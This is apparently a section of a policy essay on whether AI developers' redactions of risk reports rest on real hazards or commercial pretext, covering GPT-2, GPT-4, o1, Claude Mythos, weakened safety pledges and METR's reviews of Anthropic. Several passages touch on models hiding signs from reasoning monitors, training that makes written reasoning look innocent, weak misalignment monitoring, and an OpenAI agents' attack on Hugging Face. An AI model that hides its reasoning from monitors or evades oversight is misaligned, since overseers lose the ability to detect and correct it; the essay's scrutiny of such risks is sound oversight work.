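Neither regulator was judging whether publication would help someone cause harm. Although the EPA deals with dangerous chemicals, the companies in its statistics were trying to keep information from competitors. The statistics do show how often claims that companies prepared by themselves can fail when someone checks them. At least part of the claim failed in 39% of the EPA's cases, and 76% of the proposals made to the EMA failed. If a risk report had 20 redactions, about 8 would at least partly fail at the EPA's rate, and about 15 would fail at the EMA's.

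These rates are a starting range, and the rate for hazard claims could be above or below it. Hazard claims might fail more often because an AI developer can often expect that nobody outside the company will read the missing text, while the chemical and drug companies knew that a regulator could check their claims. The early studies of the SEC's 2019 change suggest that companies redact more when they no longer need approval, although the increase was moderate.

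Hazard claims might also fail less often, because reviewers have more reason to be cautious about them. A reviewer who is 70% sure that a passage is harmless might reject a claim about a tablet's ingredients, but not one about how to get past a biology filter. The rejection rate also depends on who has the burden of proof. The EMA rejects a claim unless the company justifies it. A reviewer who instead accepted every hazard claim that could not be disproved would reject far fewer, even if the AI developer had redacted as carelessly as a drug company.

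The rejection rates measure over-redaction and poor explanation, not pretext, because the agencies did not investigate why companies made the rejected claims. Bao, Kim and Su's work addresses motive more directly, but it gives no percentage.

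## The reasons AI developers have given for withholding information

Counting rejected claims shows how often companies try to withhold too much, but not why. AI developers have sometimes explained their reasons in announcements, interviews and private emails, which we can compare with what they did afterwards. A reason that makes a company look responsible is weak evidence of motive, because an insincere company would give it too. Awkward admissions and later conduct that put the company at a disadvantage are better evidence.

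### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory, announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible paragraphs on many subjects. It released a small version but withheld the largest, which had about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) quotes OpenAI's reason as "our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write fake news articles, impersonate others online and automate spam.

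OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. VentureBeat quotes its explanation that the delays allowed time to analyse the risks, and that findings from smaller models could guide decisions about larger ones. By August OpenAI had released a version with 774 million parameters. It planned to release the largest a few months later, but said in advance what kind of evidence might justify more secrecy, namely a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million version.

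OpenAI released the full model that November, with a report on what it had learned. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing on a scale up to 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Most of the improvement over the 355-million version was therefore already public by August, and withholding the full model protected little. Other researchers showed that extremists could train the model further to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing.

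OpenAI gave the model away nine months after first announcing it, so it was clearly not using safety as an excuse to protect a product. It's harder to dismiss the suspicion that it wanted publicity. Calling a model too dangerous to release attracts attention, and OpenAI would soon need money. It set up a for-profit arm in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had also released a language model in stages.

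Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, gave the magazine another reason. He expected AI researchers to face much higher stakes later and thought they would need precedents, which OpenAI would have to create if none existed. On this account, limiting GPT-2's release was partly practice for later decisions, and could be sensible even if the model was not very dangerous. OpenAI did not conceal this purpose, since it had called the limited release an experiment from the start, but the warning about misuse got far more attention.

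The lack of observed misuse doesn't show whether the fear was reasonable. The model may never have been good enough to interest criminals, the delay may have helped, or OpenAI may have missed some misuse. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and that a determined group could build its own copy without waiting for a release.

### An email about openness

On January 2, 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI's launch, co-founder Ilya Sutskever emailed fellow co-founder Elon Musk about an article on a "hard takeoff", a sudden, very large jump in AI's abilities. Sutskever reasoned that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person who had enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He wrote that as OpenAI got closer to its goal, "it will make sense to start being less open".

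OpenAI published the email in March 2024 to answer a lawsuit in which Musk accused it of abandoning its mission. Fortune (2024) reported that Musk had accepted the plan not to share everything, and quoted Sutskever's view that it was "totally OK to not share the science". In the fuller text on Internal Tech Emails, a site that collects technology executives' correspondence, Sutskever added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes".

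In the email, Sutskever gave a safety reason for secrecy and a self-interested reason for openness, which is almost the reverse of using a hazard claim as a pretext. He was writing privately, when OpenAI had no product to protect, so he had little reason to invent the safety argument. But the email also shows that OpenAI's early openness was partly a way to attract researchers, and that at least one founder expected it to end.

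The email is less useful for judging OpenAI's later secrecy. OpenAI published it because it helped in a lawsuit. It records one founder's thinking before the company had investors, customers or serious rivals. Someone can sincerely predict that safety will one day require secrecy, and later keep secrets mainly for commercial reasons.

### GPT-4 and o1

Seven years later OpenAI did become much less open. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, and cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It did not say which reason applied to which detail. Rivals would have wanted all of these details. It's less obvious how the model's size would help a criminal, so the safety reason was probably in large part an acceleration claim. A description of the training data might also have helped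 authors who wanted to sue OpenAI over copyright, a legal risk that neither reason covers.

Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, was more specific in an interview with *The Verge* that March. He said that safety was not yet as important a reason for withholding information as competition, though he expected it to become more important as models grew more powerful. His statement is unusually good evidence of OpenAI's motives, because putting safety first would have sounded better. It suggests that OpenAI would probably have published more about GPT-4 without competitors.

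Although OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding information, it published unflattering examples of harmful answers from early versions of GPT-4, such as advice on how to kill people cheaply. It also said it planned to give further technical details to outsiders who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Users could see a summary of this reasoning but not the original. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI said it decided not to show the original after weighing several factors, including user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of trouble.

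OpenAI hoped to monitor the model's reasoning for signs of, for example, a plan to manipulate the user. This works only if the model writes down what it is actually doing. If OpenAI trained the model to produce reasoning fit for the public, the model might learn to leave out the signs a monitor needs. But without such training, the reasoning might include offensive or dangerous text. OpenAI therefore chose to skip this training and hide the reasoning from users.

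The argument is plausible, but it supports hiding the reasoning only from ordinary users. Outside safety researchers could have read it without creating pressure to clean it up. A commercial reason explains a wider restriction, since competitors can train their models on the reasoning, a technique called *distillation*.

Later events also point to the commercial reason. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that showed users its reasoning. Within weeks OpenAI was showing more detailed summaries of its own models' reasoning, though still not the original text. Kevin Weil, its head of product, said that showing everything would lead to distillation by competitors. DeepSeek's release made hidden reasoning less attractive to customers without making OpenAI's reasoning any safer to read. However, a detailed summary can leave out dangerous text, so the change did not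 contradict OpenAI's original safety argument.

The safety reason was not clearly a pretext in either decision, because OpenAI also named competition both times. But it did not say how much each reason counted. A company can give both a true commercial reason and a true safety reason and still leave readers with the wrong idea of which was decisive.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. It said the model was a leap forward in hacking ability and gave it only to selected organisations, which would use it to secure their software in a programme called Project Glasswing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in virtually every major operating system and browser. The model also wrote working attacks without human guidance, in some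 cases for less than $50 a run.

There are good reasons to suspect a commercial motive. Calling a product too powerful to sell is excellent advertising, and the organisations that got early access were also potential customers. Restricting access also makes it harder for rivals to study or distil a model. Most outsiders could not test the claim, because they had no access to the model and Anthropic could not safely publish unfixed flaws. On June 9, Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, so a sceptic could reasonably ask how models of this class could be too dangerous in April but ready for sale in June.

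The case that Anthropic was sincere is at least as strong. Security researchers routinely tell a software maker about a flaw before they tell the public, so the maker has time to fix it. Giving defenders the model first applies the same idea to thousands of flaws at once, and it makes sense only as a temporary measure. Fable 5 had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, so Anthropic did not simply release in June what it had called dangerous in April. The company also gave up two months of general sales.

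*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in June 2026, reviewed the public evidence. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but was less sure that Mythos was much better in practice at finding them. Anthropic's hazard claim therefore had a factual basis, even if some of the excitement went beyond it. If the trend continued, other developers' models would reach the same level about seven months later, so keeping Mythos from the public could give defenders a head start but not lasting protection.

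The American government also took the danger seriously. Within days of Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department ordered the model suspended on national security grounds. Officials were not neutral, because Anthropic had recently refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. But according to the Future of Life Institute, similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model, so that dispute is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

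The June release doesn't help us choose between the two readings, because we would expect it under either. A company that wanted publicity would sell the model once it had the world's attention, and a company worried about attacks would release it once defenders had had some time and the safeguards were ready. Records of how Anthropic chose the date would be much better evidence. They would support the safety reason if managers were waiting for the safeguards to pass a test, or the commercial one if managers were waiting for enough computing capacity to serve customers.

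### Retreating from promises

A developer may also want to hide that it has weakened a promise. *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), a WBUR story that NPR stations carried in July, reported that leading companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols". The study it covered was the Future of Life Institute's index.

For the index, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and sorted it under 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release. They relied mostly on public documents and news reports, and also sent each company a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic received the highest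 grade, a C+.

The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approached agreed danger limits. The review covered nine companies, but only five had published a safety framework of their own, and these four were among them. The finding is a judgement about pledges to pause, not a count of all the promises that companies kept or broke.

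Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This could affect how harshly the reviewers graded, but it has less effect on findings that a pledge changed, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new documents. The institute's dependence on what companies publish is a more serious limit. It can't verify most of that material, so it could find promises that companies had weakened in public but not changes they had successfully hidden.

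*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is a better source for the exact wording. It scores 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Two companies revised their frameworks during the work, and the researchers compared the versions.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A danger threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, "e.g. 2x" the 2020–2024 rate | Faster than "historical rates", with no number |
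| Google DeepMind | The argument that a model is safe "will be updated" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind | Named three internal councils that oversee decisions | "Appropriate governance function" |
| xAI | Outside experts will test the safeguards | xAI may give outside experts unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI | Will notify law enforcement "immediately" | "May notify" law enforcement |

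Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. They warned that a company might have simplified its public document while keeping, or even improving, its internal practice. It might also have learned that the first version was badly designed. But without a list of the changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change is an improvement or a step backward.

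"Quietly" is therefore a fair description of some of these changes, although both the old and new versions were public. Neither company needed a hazard claim, because it could publish new wording and rely on few people comparing it with the old. The two studies are not fully independent confirmation of the same trend, because the institute used evidence on the companies' frameworks that SaferAI, the organisation behind the second study, had gathered.

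### Anthropic's new policy

Anthropic changed its policy much more openly. According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers described the remaining commitment as a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do.

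The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds regular risk reports, outside review of those reports in some circumstances, and a published "roadmap" of safety goals. Anthropic said it would openly grade its progress towards these goals, but that they were not hard commitments.

Anthropic (2026) announced the new version on the day it took effect and gave three reasons for it:

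- Tests had turned out to be less decisive than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show easily that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
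- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which had judged the highest level of security for a model's weights "currently not possible".

Anthropic added that it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safety levels, which were still undefined, loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would defeat the levels' purpose. This counts in Anthropic's favour, because loose definitions would have attracted much less criticism than rewriting the policy.

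A strong objection to Anthropic's reasons is that it originally pledged to stop if adequate protections were unavailable. If some protections are impossible, Anthropic might have had to pause, but that doesn't justify continuing. Anthropic answers with its familiar argument against pausing on its own, which may be right but also favours its business.

The old pledge was also less firm than many people thought. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic had already reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company adjust its safeguards in response to competitors if this does not increase the overall risk of severe harm, its safeguards remain more protective than theirs, and it publicly acknowledges the change. Neither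 exception would let the company weaken its protections secretly.

Anthropic's openness is strong evidence against concealment. The company explained itself at length and keeps earlier versions of the policy online, most with a marked-up copy showing what changed. The changelog in version 3.4 lists four further updates between April and July 2026.

The disclosure was not perfect. The February announcement discussed "more realistic unilateral commitments" but did not mention that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause. Anthropic's list of versions also offers no marked-up copy for version 3.0, the most important revision, perhaps because the company had rewritten so much that one would have been hard to read. Someone who read only the announcement could have missed the most controversial change, but anyone who compared the two policies could find it. Anthropic weakened the commitment without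 claiming that revealing the change would be dangerous.

### How a threshold can move unseen

Comparing versions works only if the promise is specific. Suppose a developer promises stronger safeguards once a model gives "substantial help" to someone building a biological weapon. Its staff privately decide that this means scoring 60% on an internal test. The developer publishes neither the threshold nor the scores, saying they could help an attacker.

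| Date | Private pass mark | Model's score | What the public reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60% | 55% | The model does not give substantial help |
| July, if the mark stays the same | 60% | 66% | The model gives substantial help, so we are adding safeguards |
| July, if the mark rises | 70% | 66% | The model does not give substantial help |

Raising the pass mark lets the developer avoid the new safeguards without changing the wording of its published policy. A reader who compared the January and July reports would find the same promise and the same reassuring conclusion. Publishing the test questions might be dangerous, but publishing only the pass mark, a figure such as 60%, would expose the change and give an attacker very little.

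Some published frameworks would let a company move a threshold unnoticed. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta's April 2026 framework describes its hacking thresholds partly by scores on specific tests, but discloses no pass marks for chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's framework used to give the example of doubling the pace of AI research, which outsiders could hold the company to. Now that a revision has removed the example, the company could decide that doubling is not "substantial" without outsiders knowing. These weaknesses in the published rules are not evidence that either company has moved a threshold.

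A developer might also have a good reason to raise a pass mark. Anthropic's experience with quick biology tests shows that a score that once seemed alarming can later mean little. But a developer with a good reason can usually explain it without revealing the test.

Promises about security are even harder to check. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53% overall, but 17% for protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting weights.

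A score of zero meant that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company had broken its promise. Wang and colleagues accept that a company might keep quiet about its defences for security reasons, and some of the 16 companies mostly do not develop models. But in two of their three questions on this subject, they asked whether the company had a programme to detect insider threats and whether it limited access to model weights to relevant staff. A company could answer both without describing how its defences work. If it stays silent, readers can't tell whether it has any security measures to describe.

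### Reasons and motives

Even a complete record of what developers have said would not reveal their motives. Several people usually make a decision like restricting Mythos, and they may support it for different reasons. A security engineer might worry about attacks while a sales manager looks forward to the publicity, and the company can truthfully give the engineer's reason in its announcement. Readers can't tell from the announcement whether the company would have restricted the model without the commercial reason.

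Later events only partly show whether a developer's stated reason was sincere, as with old government secrets. GPT-2 did not cause the wave of fake news that OpenAI had feared, but in February 2019 nobody had seen what people would do with a freely available model that wrote so well. A company that invented a danger to attract attention would still have been insincere even if criminals later caused the harm it described.

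The evidence in this section also comes from decisions that developers chose to explain or that became public in a lawsuit. OpenAI gave reasons for withholding GPT-2 because it wanted people to discuss them. A manager who removes an awkward paragraph from a draft risk report does not want that discussion, and may give no reason beyond a two-word label on the redaction.

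## What outside reviewers found in unredacted AI risk reports

Someone who has read the redacted text can check whether a redaction's label fits it. For AI risk reports, that person has usually worked at METR. METR lists five reviews of developers' risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, all concerning Anthropic. METR had some non-public evidence for each review, so its reviews are the most direct evidence of what an AI developer hides and whether its reasons are good.

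### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic wrote its first report of this kind as practice for ones its policy might later require. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that models already in use had a very low but not negligible chance of acting on their own in ways that helped cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic gave METR the draft with and without its planned redactions and asked METR to comment publicly on them. The table summarises METR's verdict from its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Under its current policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers about the same four criteria.

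| Criterion | What METR had to judge | What METR found |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of text Anthropic had removed, and how much | Fairly small cuts, all marked: details of data filtering, training, differences between models and internal research |
| Justification | Whether it agreed with the public reasons | It agreed |
| Balance | Whether Anthropic had weighed its own interests fairly against the public's | Reasonable; publishing would have helped transparency or safety little, or done harm |
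| Materiality | Whether any redaction bore on METR's disagreements with the report | Only the details of how far the newer models differed from older ones affected METR's assessment |

Anthropic had said that it redacted text to prevent misuse and to protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that the redacted text fell into these two categories, but its explanation was almost entirely about the commercial one. It wrote that the details would plausibly benefit competitors, and weighed that competitive interest against the need for transparency. It did not say how many redactions were meant to prevent misuse, or describe any of them. The review is therefore good evidence that Anthropic was protecting real commercial secrets, but much weaker evidence for its hazard claims.

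The material redactions concerned the step in Anthropic's argument that ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Opus 4, and between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. That step relied partly on an estimate of *effective compute*, the computing power a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without improving its algorithms. METR asked Anthropic to summarise the missing evidence. Anthropic then added to the public report that it had shared the estimate with METR, along with some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Readers learned what kind of evidence was missing, but not the figures, which METR agreed Anthropic should withhold.

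METR also disclosed that it could not directly verify the estimate, so the public had to trust METR on the most important redaction while METR itself relied on Anthropic.

METR's most useful discovery came from a checklist of assumptions it asked Anthropic to confirm, and was unrelated to the redactions. One assumption was that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first indicated that there had been a negligible amount of this pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Comparing the redacted draft with the full one would not have exposed this mistake, because Anthropic had not yet noticed it.

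METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, to see whether their accounts matched. This is one of the few methods in any of these reviews that could have caught a deliberate misstatement. METR managed only one such interview before publication and found no substantial inconsistencies.

### The reviews of March and May 2026

The March review covered a second sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, which contained the five redactions whose labels METR partly faulted. Only one of the five was labelled "public safety", and one passage is little evidence of how often hazard claims are true. If half of Anthropic's hazard claims were false, a reviewer who checked only one would still have an even chance of finding it true.

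METR reviewed the version of that report it received in February, reviewed it again after Anthropic revised it, and told readers to rely on the first review. It did the same in May. This practice prevents a developer from using a reviewer's private comments to fix a weak argument and then publishing only the praise for the fixed version.

The May review covered the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on AI automating research. Anthropic did not ask METR to judge any redactions this time. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of faster research and a staff survey, and Anthropic only summarised the results. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it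 out.

This report left some information out of the public text, as loan agreements do when they put their fees in a separate letter. It therefore had fewer visible redactions than the report on Opus 4.6 and could seem more open. Its summaries were also not fully reliable. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a "no". The error was small and probably innocent, but readers who had only the summary could not have noticed it.

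METR also criticised the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. It concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim that the risk was very low, and that it would probably have disagreed with the claim based on the report alone. It eventually agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. The main problem was a weak argument in the public text, so publishing every withheld page might not have fixed it.

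### Four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions.

That statement is valuable because it rules out unmarked material omissions, though only from the evidence that a company showed METR. A redaction can also be unjustified even if it doesn't affect METR's conclusions, for example if it hides an embarrassing episode that has no bearing on whether an agent could escape control.

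### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's next Risk Report was 186 pages long and covered February to July 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal website, the company raised its rating for two of four types of danger, though neither went above "low". The two were misalignment, which had been rated "very low", and help with known chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic disclosed an 11-month gap in its filters that it had not noticed earlier. That disclosure is some evidence that Anthropic does not routinely use redactions to hide failures.

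METR reviewed two sections of the report, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an outside review when the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote about the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The Trust could have requested one, and Mowshowitz recommended that it do so next time.

The October review covered the section on misalignment and was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

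In this case, the withheld text made the company look worse. That is consistent with a pretext, but also with an honest hazard claim, because examples of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. Anthropic could have withheld the examples but still said in the public version that they showed weaknesses. METR did roughly this in its review. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact that finding and did neither, so it apparently did not think the general conclusion was too dangerous to publish.

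### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The other section METR reviewed was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Brinsa compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator was at 1.97 times the earlier pace, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

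The number matters because doubling the pace of progress is one way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the baseline is the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to research. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment or see the unredacted text. In its review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

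Anthropic's public sentence gave its best estimate but left out its doubt, which readers needed to know that the company might already have crossed its own threshold. A weather forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 45% would mislead people in the same way by announcing only that it will not rain. Anthropic can still defend the sentence, because its best estimate was below two and it suspected that the true figure was lower still. The sentence was also literally true of METR's figure of 1.97.

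The private sentence describes no method, and the speed-up itself was already public, so concern about helping rivals would be a poor reason to withhold it. If Anthropic withheld it for that reason, the report was over-redacted.

It is harder to say whether it was also a pretext. Anthropic had an obvious reason to prefer the calmer wording, but an editor might also have cut the sentence to simplify a long document. As in *Reynolds*, the public statement can reasonably be read as true, so dishonesty is hard to prove even with both texts. A record of who changed the wording, and why, would be much better evidence.

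Anthropic was more forthcoming in early November. Cotra reports that the company stated in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Its models had improved since August, so the two statements do not contradict each other. But a company can be sued for misleading investors about a risk, which may have made Anthropic's lawyers less willing to leave out the doubt.

### The November assessment

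On the same day as its review of that section, METR published a much more thorough study of the same question. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

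METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It guessed that AI caused most of the increase, perhaps 80%. The estimates METR could publish relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
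|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Index scores of Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index scores with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

A reader with only these figures can't tell whether Anthropic has passed a factor of two. METR had more evidence. A note at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for them. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential material that "could accelerate other AI developers".

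This is almost purely an acceleration claim. Anthropic did not say that the evidence would help a terrorist, so it can't be accused of presenting a business secret as a biological hazard. But even METR, which had read the evidence, could not tell from it whether Anthropic was worried about safety or about losing its lead over competitors.

The claim is plausible for some of the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might stop research from speeding up further. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is AI systems building better AI systems.) An account of where Anthropic's research does and doesn't get stuck would help rivals decide what to spend money on. The public would also want to read it, because the bottlenecks largely determine whether progress will keep accelerating.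 The same facts are commercially valuable, possibly dangerous to spread, and central to judging the risk, so a label on the redaction can't separate the commercial reason for withholding them from the safety reason.

The claim is less convincing for evidence that contains only a result. METR had access to Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and to forecasts of how a future model would perform. A rival could use these to decide, for example, how much to invest in AI tools for its own staff. But a rounded figure, or a statement that the evidence pointed above or below two, would reveal much less than the underlying data. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

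The redactions did not hide an alarming conclusion. Cotra read the public version and judged that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, a more worrying conclusion than Anthropic's own. Anthropic would not have let METR publish an estimate of two if it had been trying to conceal how fast it was moving. But rapid progress attracts investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, so publishing the conclusion while keeping the evidence from its rivals might have suited it commercially.

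METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain. Publishing the evidence might not settle the question, but this uncertainty is also a reason to let more people see it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) had argued in September that the study of losing control of AI is too young for the public to rely on auditors' verdicts. Financial auditors apply long-established rules, but there are no agreed rules for deciding whether AI has doubled the speed of research, so two competent reviewers could read the same data and disagree. Other researchers can't find out whether they would have reached METR's conclusion, because most of the best evidence is redacted.

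Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all, and suggested that Congress obtain the full version. This is reasonable for one report, but if accepting redactions on those terms became normal, developers could give reviewers more and more access while the public learned little more than the reviewers' overall conclusion.

### Who controls what reviewers publish

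In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside reviewers editorial independence. Dario Amodei wrote that reviewers should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had privately sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, citing two unnamed people who knew about the talks. The sources said the companies feared that reviewers working inside their offices would carry secrets to rivals. Possible precautions included having employees watch reviewers at work and barring reviewers from working inside two developers at once.

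Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least October 5, but that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have moved on. Anthropic replied that the account did not describe all its work with reviewers. It said that reviewers it had worked with before controlled their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept the right to approve new reviewers' reports until they had learned how its models work. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removed confidential details and that reviewers could disclose when it had made large cuts.

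Anthropic's reply is difficult to reconcile with METR's later disclosures, which show that METR did not decide everything it published. METR had worked with Anthropic for more than a year. A week after the reply, it disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed its review of the misalignment section, and in November it disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence. Anthropic may have meant that reviewers choose their conclusions, which is consistent with everything METR has said. It may also have been describing its new arrangements rather than the older terms under which METR agreed to the October review.

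The reported talks also allow a rare comparison between the reasons developers give in private and in public. In Reuters' account, the companies were worried about trade secrets. Two days later, Anthropic announced that METR would get access similar to an employee's, and explained why it could not publish everything. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote first that some of the information could help malicious actors, a concern that does not appear in Reuters' account of the companies' reasons, and then that some was commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training.

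This discrepancy is small and could have an innocent explanation. The talks were about reviewers who might later work for a competitor, and a reviewer is far more likely to take a training method to a rival than to give a weapon recipe to a terrorist. Anthropic also named the commercial reason openly. Still, if the reporting is right, the commercial reason was the one the companies thought worth arguing about.

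METR set out its own terms on October 14, between the Reuters story and Anthropic's announcement. Under these terms, which applied to its November reviews, a developer may make redactions, but METR may disclose them. The table compares the terms of four reviews. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) describes the OpenAI review, in which METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face.

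| Review | What the developer could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot report, October 2025 | Check the text before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement | Anthropic changed nothing |
| OpenAI's agents, August 2026 | Remove non-public information | Reviewers revised structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments; they said they had identified any relevant exclusions |
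| Anthropic's section on misalignment, October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions; METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments |
| Acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Remove non-public information | Anthropic removed a majority of the most informative evidence |

Anthropic redacted a great deal of the November assessment but nothing in the October review, over which it had the most power. This is probably because METR had seen only the internal risk report in October, whereas in November it had eleven weeks of interviews and internal data, including facts that a competitor would pay for. Deeper access therefore produces better-informed verdicts but also more text that the developer wants to remove.

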